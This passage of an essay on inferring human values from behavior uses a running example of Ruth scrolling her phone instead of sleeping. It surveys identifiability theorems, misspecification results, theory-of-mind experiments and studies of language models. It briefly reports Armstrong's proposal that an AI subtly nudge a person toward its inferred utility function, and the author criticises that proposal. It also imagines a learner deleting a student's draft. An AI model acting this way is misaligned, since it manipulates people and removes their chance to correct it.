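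Training a large model only to predict people wouldn't be enough either, according to the same essay. Human values appear at a particular level of description, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics, and scoring a model on prediction doesn't keep it at that level. One reader proposed that the AI find every reasonable way to extend a person's answers, invent cases where those extensions disagree, and ask the person about those cases. The essay's author doubted that people would answer well, partly because they protect their self-image when they talk about distant situations. I think this procedure would help with questions where Ruth's considered answer is what we want. It can't distinguish between accounts of her that agree on every answer she would give.

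Armstrong suggested that if the finished utility function were safe, we might want the AI to nudge the person subtly towards it, because people tend to rebel when a machine tells them what they want. Another critic asked why people couldn't simply change the function whenever they disagreed with it. The objection seems right to me. If the AI misreads Ruth and then nudges her into agreeing, we lose the disagreement that could have revealed its mistake.

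### Which choices should count?

Economists also have to decide when a choice is good evidence of what someone wants. In US workplace retirement plans, about 50% of employees had joined after a year if they had to tick a box to join, about 70% if they had to choose one way or the other, and about 90% if the employer enrolled them unless they opted out. These rates can't all show what employees really prefer.

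One response is to avoid guessing at hidden preferences. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed an *unambiguous choice relation*, written P*. Roughly, x P* y holds if the person never chooses y when x is available. Under weak assumptions the relation has no cycles, so it can be used to measure welfare. Bernheim explains in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that the motive is to respect choice directly, without unverifiable assumptions about the objectives behind it.

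In Ruth's small world she never sleeps when she could scroll, so by this criterion scrolling is better for her. If at noon she accepts an app that will lock her phone at eleven, she chooses sleep when deciding at noon and scrolling when deciding at night, so the criterion ranks neither above the other. It also can't rank the coffee mug against any sum between what buyers would pay for it and what owners would accept.

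Bernheim and Rangel show that no criterion can settle more comparisons than theirs without sometimes overruling a choice. They accept that their criterion leaves some cases open and allow for "principled refinements". For Ruth, the obvious refinement is to disregard choices made after eleven at night, but that relies on the same assumption about calm choices.

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, are more willing to overrule choices. They list five conditions that make a choice less trustworthy: accepting a default, complexity, little personal experience, marketing by third parties, and trade-offs between now and later. Ruth's scrolling involves at least the last of these, and probably marketing too. They also describe six approaches that together help identify what people really prefer, but two of them give different answers for Ruth. Asking her what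 she prefers suggests sleep. Looking at what people settle on after long experience suggests the phone, since she has had years to learn how late nights affect her and still scrolls. When two reasonable methods conflict like this, someone has to decide which counts for more, because her choices don't settle it.

### What if the assumption is slightly wrong?

Even a good assumption about how people make decisions will be a little wrong, and researchers call this mismatch *misspecification*. Steinhardt and Evans give everyday examples. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an AI that assumes she knew the opening hours infers that she wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting his passwords, an AI that assumes he remembers them concludes that he enjoys resetting them.

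They also simulated Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and starts on the last day. A rational person would start on the first day or never. After she has put it off for six days, a model that assumes rationality with random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she writes it, the model attributes all her behavior to noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it began. A model that allows for the possibility that she overweights the present never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

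A mistake like this may barely reduce a model's predictive accuracy. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth. A model that infers the person loves boring tasks is right 99% of the time, and could easily be more accurate than one that identifies the goal but gets a few details wrong.

How small must the errors be? Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 when the two rank all policies the same way, and by 0.5 they have little to do with each other. An assumed planner f is *ε-robust* to a real planner g if a learner that assumes f and watches someone who follows g always infers a reward function within ε of the true one. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that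 the learner stays within ε when its assumption is correct, and that the person never does anything impossible under f. Their fourth theorem is about the discount rate:

Let f_γ be a planner that gives the same policy for any two reward functions that differ by potential shaping with discount γ. If γ₁ ≠ γ₂, then f_γ₁ is not ε-robust to misspecification with f_γ₂ for any ε < 0.5. This holds in every environment where some choice of action affects what happens next, whichever discount we use to measure the distance between reward functions.

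The theorem covers optimal and noisily rational planners, and γ₁ and γ₂ can be as close as we like. To see why, suppose the learner assumes that Ruth discounts by 0.98 a night and her real discount is 0.99. The learner then treats adding Φ(s) − 0.98Φ(s′) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as harmless. At her real discount these additions don't quite cancel:

Φ(s) − 0.98Φ(s′) = [Φ(s) − 0.99Φ(s′)] + 0.01Φ(s′)

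The part in brackets cancels, but the remainder is a real reward for reaching s′. If Φ is 1,000 for "has spent the evening on her phone", the learner may conclude that each such evening is worth 10 extra points to her, even though her true rewards are no larger than 1. Her behavior does not rule this out. If the discounts are closer together, a larger Φ produces the same error.

Their fifth theorem gives the same kind of result for errors about how the world responds to actions. Another theorem shows that a slight change in a person's behavior can correspond to a very different reward function. For example, a noisily rational person who barely prefers sleep to the phone chooses each about half the time, and so does one who barely prefers the phone, so a small error about how people act can lead an observer to mistake one preference for the other.

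Under the noisily rational model, we still rank policies correctly if we are wrong only about how random people are, because extra randomness has the same effect as shrinking all the rewards. More generally, the model tolerates a difference between the person and the assumed planner exactly when the person acts as that planner would on a slightly different reward function. It doesn't tolerate Ruth's giving in, because a noisily rational person would act as she does only if they valued sleep less than scrolling.

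Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they prove a bad worst case for actions that can vary continuously. For any data and any margin of error, there is a person who stays within that margin of the assumed planner and whose inferred reward is badly wrong. But the proof works by giving this person a bias at precisely the actions that appear in the data, which is an unlikely coincidence.

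To exclude such people they assume *log-concavity*. Intuitively, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most

(2/c) · (average difference between the real and the assumed policy)

where c depends on how strongly behavior responds to rewards, and a standard measure called KL divergence gives the difference between policies. So a better model of people guarantees a smaller bound on the error. In simulations with shortsighted or overconfident agents, the error shrank as the model improved. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player sets a spacecraft down on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed planner came closer to the way they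 really played, the inferred location of the pad became more accurate.

Skalse and Abate object that this analysis assumes a unique reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that log-concavity is hard to interpret. Another difficulty is that the bound compares the real and assumed policies *at the true reward*. In the game, the experimenters knew where the pad was, but nobody can calculate how far our model of Ruth is from the real Ruth without already knowing what she wants. The experiments show that small errors needn't be disastrous when the reward is a single unknown number, but they are weaker evidence about a whole set of human values.

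Getting the type of error right may matter most. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that wrongly assuming noisy rationality badly damaged inference, both in random simulated environments and in a driving task. In many cases, knowing the kind of bias but not its strength was enough for a large improvement. These experiments measure typical results, so they don't contradict the theorem about discounts, which concerns the worst reward function a learner might settle on. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might keep their theorems from applying, as long as the true one remains.

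Training AI systems on people's comparisons of behavior requires similar assumptions. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that the usual method assumes people prefer whichever clip contains more reward. Under that assumption, people would prefer a clip of a car speeding towards a wall that ends just before the crash over one of a car that escapes with a scrape. Knox and colleagues assume instead that people judge how good the decisions were. They prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, while the usual assumption can fail to do so. Their model also predicted people's choices better in a grid-world task.

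*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that some predictions about new situations hold under every model that fits the behavior. It also describes cases where researchers can take the reward as given, such as a server's desire to win the game, and infer the player's beliefs instead. Biechy and colleagues note that recommendation systems that learn only from passive behavior can fall into feedback loops. For example, a feed that takes scrolling as a sign of what a user likes will give that user more to scroll through.

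### The people an assumption leaves out

The builder might now propose to trust regret, give calm choices more weight than tired ones, and allow for people who give too much weight to the present. This would probably work for most people. The breaker then offers a counterexample, such as Tom, who apologizes for his late nights out of habit, or Nora, who loves her phone but never admits it.

The builder can reply with Armstrong's view that the assumption defines the reward. If regret is part of what wanting means, then Nora wants to sleep, whatever she may feel on her evenings with the phone. But Armstrong asks whether we judge an assumption to give a good definition, and he doubts that regret does when someone is thanking a relative for a present. By that standard, Tom's case counts against the builder.

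The builder can add that regret doesn't count when it comes from a strict upbringing. The breaker can then describe a woman whose parents were strict about bedtimes and who agrees with them. Every exception needs a description, and adding these descriptions moves the builder back towards writing out each person's values by hand. If the builder hasn't restricted the possible reward functions, the breaker can use an ordinary person as a counterexample, such as someone whose discount factor is 0.99 instead of 0.98.

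## Does people's skill at reading one another show that values can be inferred?

Ruth's sister comes to stay. She hears videos through the wall at one in the morning and complaints at breakfast, and by the third day she is sure that Ruth wants to sleep but can't put the phone down. She reaches this conclusion without a definition of regret or a list of exceptions to it. People draw conclusions like hers all the time, and they must be right more often than chance, or nobody could choose a present or comfort a friend. This suggests a simple argument against pessimism, which is that people infer what others want from what they do, so the inference is possible and a machine could learn to make it too.

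Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their result applies to people as well as to machines. The AI in the theorem has Ruth's whole policy, which still fits every reward function, and the sister has seen only one week of Ruth's life. If the sister is right, she must have arrived with some idea of how people's wants turn into actions. Most visitors would agree with her, so they must have much the same idea. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share priors that go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation. These priors are normative assumptions, and people rarely notice them because a theory of mind is much easier to use than to write down.

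One could object that the sister learned her assumptions from her own feelings, since she has been tired herself and has reached for her phone while wishing she wouldn't. Feelings are not behavior, so the theorem doesn't rule this out. But to apply what she learned to Ruth, she has to assume that Ruth's mind works like hers. Ruth's behavior can't confirm this, because Nora, who loves her evenings on the phone, acts exactly as Ruth does.

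People's everyday skill at reading one another is therefore evidence that a workable set of assumptions exists and that a human brain can hold it. How much this helps a value learner depends on what the assumptions are and how often they lead to correct inferences.

### What observers take for granted

Some of the assumptions appear before a child can walk. *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments in which 80 babies watched animations. In one, a circle sets off towards a square or a triangle, and a barrier drops in its way. To reach the square, the circle jumps a low barrier but turns back from a medium one. To reach the triangle, it jumps the medium barrier but turns back from a high one. Suppose the low, medium and high barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to jump, and the circle jumps only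 when the reward is greater than the effort. Then the square is worth between 1 and 2 units to it, and the triangle between 2 and 3.

The barriers then disappear, and the circle has to choose between the two. Babies tend to look longer at events that surprise them, and they looked for 28 seconds on average when the circle chose the square, against 22 when it chose the triangle. The pattern was the same when the barriers were replaced with ramps of different steepness (31 seconds against 27) or gaps in the floor (23 against 17). The circle had reached both targets equally often and its jumps had taken equally long, so counts and timing alone can't explain the difference. Babies seem to expect an agent to choose whatever gives it the greatest reward minus effort. The experiments don't show whether they learn this by watching others and moving their own limbs or have it from the beginning.

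The babies' rule gives the wrong answer about Ruth, at least in her sister's view. Every evening Ruth spends on the phone leaves her with a miserable morning, and she keeps doing it, so by the babies' reasoning the phone must be worth a great deal to her.

Adults seem to use a more elaborate version of the same rule. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that observers have a model of how a rational agent would pursue each possible goal, and use it to infer the goal that best explains what they see. They note that the evidence alone doesn't determine an answer, so observers need strong prior knowledge. They tested the idea on 16 adults, who watched animations of dots crossing a maze with three marked goals. The animations stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was.

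In some mazes, a dot went the long way around a wall that had a gap in it. Viewers thought it was probably not heading for B, since the gap was the shortest way to B. If the dot then turned towards B, they quickly changed their minds. The most successful model allowed a dot to switch goals, and its predictions correlated at 0.97 with the viewers' ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. A model in which each dot kept one goal had to treat detours as random noise, and reached only 0.82.

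A much cruder rule, which used only the latest movements, scored 0.96, so overall fit hardly distinguishes the theories. Cases where the latest movements were ambiguous provide better evidence. In those cases, viewers still took the earlier detour into account and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the crude rule gave them about equal ratings.

The success of the goal-switching model gives observers a way to explain odd behavior like Ruth's without calling it a mistake. We could say that she wants her phone at eleven at night and sleep at eight in the morning, and always does what she wants at the time. An AI that accepted this account would have to decide which of her wants to serve.

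*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to beliefs. In its main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch. He walks past a Korean food truck to see what is parked behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had hoped to find a Mexican truck, although there isn't one in the animation. Across 73 scenarios, the model's estimates had a correlation with the average ratings of 16 viewers of 0.91 for the student's desires and 0.78 for his beliefs. Removing the effort of walking from the model lowered the correlation for desires to about 0.75, and removing the possibility of false beliefs lowered it to about 0.72. Either change reduced the correlation for beliefs almost to zero.

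They generated 78 scenarios but left the five most like Ruth's evenings out of the analysis, because the student's movements in them did not fit the assumption of a rational agent.

Choices between objects give similar results. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) showed participants 47 choices made by another person and asked them to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular item. Taking one candy instead of two others suggests a strong liking for it, but taking one electric shock instead of two suggests very little, because almost anyone would. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to AI systems. They report that the original participants' rankings correlated with the predictions of a model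 that assumes a noisily rational chooser at 0.98 for candies and between 0.90 and 0.93 for shocks, depending on how the model defined a preference.

All these models assume a planner that is rational apart from random slips, so they imply that Ruth loves her phone. Her sister evidently assumes something else. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers preferences while allowing for false beliefs and for plans that change as a temptation gets closer. Human subjects given the same observations of an agent moving around a grid also explained some of its choices by such failings. So people's skill at reading one another includes some knowledge of how others go wrong, as well as an expectation that they will mostly act sensibly.

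### Agreement and accuracy

The correlations in these experiments measure how closely a model matched observers' conclusions, not whether those conclusions were correct. The animations had no correct answer to check against, because the circle and the student wanted nothing. Evans and colleagues also relied on human judgment, testing whether their program inferred preferences correctly by asking impartial people to do the same task.

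Observers can agree with one another and all be wrong. In a well-known illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. We can show that nearly everyone misjudges the lengths by measuring the lines. Similarly, viewers who know the student's tastes can infer from his walk which trucks are behind the building, and we can check by looking there. It is much harder to find an independent way to check what someone wants.

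Guesses about a person's values are usually checked against what that person says. When a patient is unconscious, doctors often ask relatives which treatment the patient would choose. Researchers test such predictions by asking patients who can still answer what treatment they would want in hypothetical illnesses, and separately asking their relatives to predict the answers. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies of this kind and found that relatives and other stand-ins predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. Stand-ins chosen by the patient were no more accurate, and neither were those who had already discussed treatment with the patient.

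With two possible answers, 68% is better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin, but some of that advantage may need no insight into the particular patient. If 65 patients in 100 would accept a treatment, a stranger who always guessed "yes" would be right 65% of the time.

Trying to see things from another person's side doesn't seem to help people read them much more accurately. In 25 experiments published in 2018, Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley told some participants to take another person's perspective before judging, for example, whether a smile was genuine or which activities a spouse would enjoy. They found no consistent improvement in accuracy, though participants sometimes became more confident. Talking to the other person did improve accuracy.

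That helps anyone who can talk to Ruth, but her answers are part of her policy, just as a patient's answers are part of his. A patient may refuse a treatment out of a passing fear and be wrong about what matters most to him. A relative is marked correct for predicting the refusal and gets no credit for knowing that he would be glad of the treatment afterwards. The 68% therefore measures how well relatives predict patients' policies.

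Choices can also reveal errors in how we read people. Liu, Geng and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, who found that people expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than they are, underestimating both risk avoidance and risk seeking. Baker and colleagues had suspected something similar. They thought people's inferences were probably accurate for simple activities that people plan well, such as walking to get food. But observers may also assume good planning in areas where people plan poorly, which could be why demonstrations of human irrationality surprise us so much.

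Checking a guess about someone's values against their choices can reveal only errors in prediction. Ruth's sister and a neighbor who thinks Ruth loves her phone could make the same predictions about her evenings and complaints, even though they disagree about what she values. Evolution probably provided no stricter check. It would have favored ancestors who could predict their rivals and friends, but two theories of other minds that make the same predictions would have been equally useful for that. It would also have favored parents whose guesses about a child led them to keep the child alive, whether or not they were right about what the child wanted.

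Researchers could get closer to an independent measure of what people want by giving them goals. They could offer one volunteer a prize for reaching a red door and another a prize for reaching a blue door, film them both, and ask observers to identify each volunteer's goal. This would test how well we read goals that people pursue competently, but not how well we read Ruth, because nobody can give a volunteer both the wish to sleep and the weakness that defeats it. An actor could imitate both, but the actor's real goal would be to give a good performance.

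The lack of an independent standard matters more where observers disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Joan Miller compared how Americans and Indians explained the same behavior. American adults more often referred to the person's character, and Indian adults to the circumstances and people's duties. Miller attributed this to different cultural ideas of what a person is, rather than to differences in what the two groups knew, so more facts would not necessarily make them agree. One visitor might think that Ruth is undisciplined, while another might think that she works until ten and has only the night to herself. An AI that blamed her character would lock the phone, while an AI that blamed her job would try to get her home earlier.

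Such disagreements are harder to settle if Armstrong is right that we impose the division between a person's wants and mistakes. In that case, shared human judgment is part of what makes something count as a value, and we don't need an independent standard where everyone agrees. But where Miller's two groups explain a person differently, no further fact would show which group is right.

### Have language models absorbed the skill?

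The learner in the theorem begins without assumptions, but an AI doesn't have to. Language models learn from text in which people constantly describe what others want and where they went wrong. This text reflects people's shared assumptions, although nobody has written them out as rules.

Liu, Geng and colleagues tested this by giving the 47 choices to five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo could not rank all the choices at once, so the researchers had every model compare them in pairs, 1,081 in all, and say which choice was stronger evidence of a preference. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before answering, its ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 for candies and 0.87 for shocks. When it answered immediately, the correlation for candies was 0.65. The models may have seen the original study in training, but the researchers reworded the task and shuffled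 the items, so memory is unlikely to explain the results.

The models seem to have learned something specifically human, not just the theory of rational choice. People followed that theory less closely for shocks than for candies, and for shocks GPT-4o's ranking correlated more strongly with people's (0.87) than with the theory's (0.74 at best).

The same models were much worse at predicting what people do. The researchers used 9,831 problems from a large dataset of human choices between gambles, such as five dollars for certain or a 50% chance of ten dollars. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing first, it nearly always predicted that people would take the gamble with the higher average payoff, and its predictions correlated at 0.94 with that rule. People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with the rule and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices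 of monkeys, its answers came closer to the human choices.

Liu, Geng and colleagues conclude that the models, like people, overestimate how rational people are. They did not ask people to predict choices in the same gambles, so they can't say whether models or people overestimate more. One explanation they suggest is that editors remove mistakes from the books and articles that models learn from. They recommend using one model to match how people behave and another to match how people expect others to behave.

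A value learner needs more than a model of how people behave or a model of how they read each other. The first would predict Ruth's evenings, and the second would predict that most visitors think she wants to sleep. A machine can learn what visitors would say by observation, since that is a fact about human behavior. But to act on what they say, it also has to assume that they are right, and observation doesn't establish that for a machine any more than it does for Ruth's sister.

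More recent models may be better at both predicting and reading people. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested language models with experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. On questions of preference, the answers became more like people's as the models became larger and more advanced, while on questions of belief the most advanced models often answered rationally. The models were making their own choices, which is a different task from working out what somebody else wants.

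Other tests found that models' own choices differ from people's in ways that could matter if a model judged people by what it would do itself. According to *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), people are far less consistent when they choose between losses than between gains, while Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash showed the opposite pattern in some tests. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that every model distorted probabilities more than people did in a gambling task, and that some models were more cautious than people and others more reckless. A model that relied on its own reactions might mistake someone's wavering over a loss for indifference.

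*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) warns that even when models and people make the same choices, we can't conclude that the same mechanism produces them. The warning also applies to inferring preferences. A model could rank 47 choices about candy as people do but by a different mechanism, and the difference might appear only with unusual people, who matter most for a worst-case method.

### Typical people and every possible person

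People's everyday skill at reading one another is good evidence that value learning can work to some extent for typical people. Observers with ordinary assumptions can often tell what somebody is after, at least in simple settings, and a machine can learn to give similar answers. The relatives' 68% accuracy suggests that the skill is less reliable for difficult questions, even when the right answer is simply what the person would say. An AI that read people as well as their relatives do, and asked when it was unsure, could still be useful for the narrow aims Christiano described, such as arranging an appointment.

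The skill also works for some unusual people. Tom, who apologizes for his late nights out of habit, would fool a visitor for a week. But an old friend might notice that he never apologizes to people who stay up late themselves, or hear him admit that he sounds like his father. Because Tom behaves differently from Ruth in some situations, an observer can tell them apart with more evidence and the same ordinary assumptions about people.

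People's skill at reading one another fails with Nora because she never behaves differently from Ruth. The sister, every other visitor, and any model that had learned from their remarks would tell Nora to put the phone down, and nothing she ever did or said would show them that they were wrong. A builder could exclude her by promising success only for people whom patient observers would eventually read correctly. The method would then succeed by definition for everyone in that class, but nobody could check whether a particular person belonged to it.

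## Can mistakes that all people share make values identifiable?

An AI that can't infer Ruth's values from her behavior alone could also observe other people. If people err in much the same way, for example by overrating whatever is close at hand, the AI could work out their shared planner from millions of lives and then use it to calculate what each person wants. It would have millions of outputs from that planner. One life supplies only one output and none of the inputs, which gave a simplicity prior very little to work with.

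The assumption would also rule out the breaker's best case, in which Ruth and Nora behave alike but want different things, because they can't share a planner that turns different wants into different behavior. Someone would still have to find out which planner people share.

### Why more people are not enough

Suppose n people share the planner p, and person i has the reward function R_i. An observer sees n policies:

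p(R_i) = π_i

Now take any one-to-one relabelling s of reward functions, meaning a rule that replaces each reward function with another and never gives two of them the same replacement. Define a new planner that first undoes the relabelling, and give each person the relabelled reward function:

p′(R) = p(s⁻¹(R)), R′_i = s(R_i)

The two changes cancel:

p′(R′_i) = p(s⁻¹(s(R_i))) = p(R_i) = π_i

Everyone behaves exactly as before for any n. Watching people in many environments doesn't help either, because the planner then takes the environment w as a second input, and the s⁻¹ in p′(w, R) = p(w, s⁻¹(R)) cancels s in every environment.

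The reversed accounts are the special case s(R) = −R, in which everyone hates whatever they do. Other relabellings are much more believable. In the first account in the table below, people in bed do whatever they value more. In the second, a phone within reach counts double when people choose. The relabelling halves the value of scrolling in bed.

| Person | What they do in bed | Value of phone and sleep, if people do what they value more | Value of phone and sleep, if a phone within reach counts double |
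|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Scrolls | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Omar | Sleeps | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.3 and 0.9 |
| Lena | Scrolls | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.2 |

Under both accounts, Omar wants to sleep and Lena wants her phone, but Ruth wants her phone under one and sleep under the other. A million more people would each fit both accounts too.

Pooling people's behavior rules out one of the degenerate accounts. If everyone shared a planner that ignored its reward function, everyone would act alike, and they don't. But pooling doesn't rule out the account on which people want whatever they do, because everyone could share the same greedy planner and differ only in their reward functions.

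Pooling is more useful once there is a model of the planner. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines data from many tasks by assuming that the tasks share a simple structure and that all rewards use the same normalization, so no single task has to cover every situation. In its experiments, estimates from one task sometimes got the direction of the rewards backwards in places that the task never reached, and pooling corrected them. The environments were artificial, so the researchers knew the true rewards.

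### Anchors and restricted families

An *anchor* is a task or person whose reward function we already know. Suppose we know that Ruth values scrolling on her phone at 0.4 and sleep at 0.6, and that Omar values them at 0.3 and 0.9. Suppose also that people's only mistake is to multiply the value of scrolling by some common factor m when a phone is within reach. With phones within reach, Ruth scrolls, so 0.4m is more than 0.6 and m is more than 1.5. Omar sleeps, so 0.3m is less than 0.9 and m is less than 3. A stranger who sleeps with a phone within reach must therefore value sleep more than 1.5 times as much as scrolling. A stranger who scrolls might prefer either, and we would need to see other choices to find out.

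The anchors helped this much only because we had assumed what form the mistake takes. Without that assumption, Ruth's small world, with its four policies, allows about 4.3 billion planners. Knowing one person's reward function gives us the planner's output for that one input, which leaves about 1.1 billion planners. Each further anchor on a new reward function divides the number by four, but we still don't know the planner's output for the reward functions we haven't anchored.

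Restricting the family of planners can also make values identifiable without anchors, provided that the family doesn't contain both p and its relabelled version p′. If we allow only people who overrate the near future and sometimes make random mistakes, we rule out the reversed planners. But a family that allows every value of m contains both accounts of Ruth. To choose between them, we would also have to restrict her rewards, for instance by assuming that an hour on the phone is worth the same to her wherever the phone is.

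Another restriction limits the size of people's mistakes without describing them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines the behavior of several imperfect people by assuming a bound on each person's regret, which is how far they fall short of the best policy. It rejects any reward function under which someone's regret would exceed their bound. A tight enough bound excludes reversal, because a person's regret under R and their regret under −R add up to the gap between the best policy and the worst. If the bound is less than half of that gap, R and −R can't both satisfy it. Ruth's nights are a harder case because, if she wants to sleep, her regret in bed is as large as it can be. Any bound loose enough to allow for that also allows her to be making an equally large mistake about something else, such as her job or her choice of friends.

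### Biases written in by hand

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, specified a family of planners in detail. Its agents use *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, and Alice values a meal at a vegetarian cafe at 18 and a donut at 10. When she sets out, the donut shop is three steps away and the cafe five, so the donut is worth 10/4 = 2.5 and the meal 18/6 = 3, and she heads for the cafe. When the shop is one step away and the cafe three, the donut is worth 5 and the meal 4.5, so she buys the donut. Alice is *naive*, because she didn't foresee that her preference would change. Beth has the same tastes but is *sophisticated*, so she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

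The program works out which combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and random error best explain an agent's movements. In one test, the agent ate at the donut shop twice, then took Beth's detour to the cafe on a third trip. The program estimated a 59% probability that the agent prefers the cafe, while a version that did not model temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% (±7 points) thought the agent prefers the cafe. Because they were almost evenly split, their agreement with the program is weak evidence that it was right.

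The detour affects the program's inference so much because the program has few other ways to explain it. In the program, a restaurant is worth the same to the agent whatever route the agent takes, so the program can't infer that the agent enjoys long walks. People seem to make a similar assumption. When Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to rate explanations for the detour, avoiding temptation scored higher than enjoying a long walk.

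Even a perfect description of a bias can leave the reward function uncertain. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies agents whose discounting the observer knows exactly. In its example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits have a reward of 30. The agent divides a reward t steps away by 1 + kt. With k = 1, joining and exercising looks worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 in advance, so a naive person joins. At the gym, exercising looks worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

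A second person might gain 1 from the act of joining, lose 1 by exercising, and not care about the benefits of exercise. This person also values joining at 1 and exercising at −1 when the time comes, so they too join and go home. Even if both people make random mistakes, they make them equally often. Without discounting, the first would gain 13 in total from exercising, while the second would do best to join and never exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity exists in nearly every environment, unless the standard we use to decide what is best discounts the next step exactly as the person does. Their result concerns what we can learn from a single environment, though, and a different environment could tell these two people apart. For example, if both were offered a pill that gave the benefits of exercise, only the first would want it.

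### Learning the planner from data

Nobody has a full list of human biases, and a program with the wrong list can badly misjudge what people value. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A program that accounts only for impatience might conclude that the student enjoys late nights of writing. It could then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

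They tried to learn the planner instead, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. The demonstrators were twelve kinds of simulated people, including shortsighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, who moved around grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. The program saw 8,000 examples, and assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar grids. Shah and colleagues knew that this was not enough, since a person who maximizes a reward and one who minimizes its negative act alike on every grid. So they added one of two further assumptions:

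- **Known rewards.** The network learns the planner from 7,000 examples that come with the correct reward functions, and then infers the rewards for the other 1,000.
- **Near-optimality.** The network first learns to imitate perfect planners, and then adjusts both the planner and the rewards to fit what people do.

To score each version, they gave the inferred rewards to a perfect planner and measured what fraction of the maximum possible true reward it collected. They also tested how well each version predicted people's moves after the walls had moved.

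| What the program assumes | Reward collected, average over all simulated people | Moves predicted, for a person who never errs |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the planner stays the same | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| The person is optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| The person is noisily rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| The person starts out near-optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Some rewards are known | 89.5% | 62.0% |

The version without an anchor predicted behavior best but was almost useless for inferring values. Each of the added assumptions fixed this and worked better than assuming a particular planner. Assuming known rewards helped only slightly more than assuming near-optimality, partly because most of the simulated people were close to optimal.

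The neural network also planned imperfectly. For people who never erred, an exact planning algorithm collected 98.1% of the possible reward, against 86.9% for the network with known rewards. The exact algorithm did better even on the biased people, as long as they didn't also act at random. When they did, it could do far worse. For the noisily rational people, it collected 8.7%, against 91.4% for the network with known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that for the foreseeable future a learner would need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as flexibility.

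In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Shah said he couldn't formally define "the same planner", because a single planner can contain a separate instruction for every environment. He needed a *simple* planner that works everywhere, and he relied on the tendency of neural networks to find simple solutions. The method therefore depends on a simplicity prior as well as on its anchor. Shah had also come to doubt that an AI could safely learn a reward function from behavior and then maximize it. He thought it more likely that an assistant would infer what people want as a small part of its work, and would also ask questions and accept correction.

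Filan suggested obtaining known rewards from real people by paying them in lottery tickets, as experimental economists do. If people want the prize at all, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much to them as one, because they double the chance of winning. This holds for people who weigh chances as standard decision theory requires, but the Allais paradox shows that many don't, so even this method assumes something about the planner.

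Anchors of this kind are also hard to find for temptation. An experimenter can pay Ruth in tickets for solving puzzles and learn what mistakes she makes with puzzles. But if the experimenter pays her to put down the phone, her choice depends on how much she values the phone, which is what we wanted to find out.

### Mistakes that reveal more

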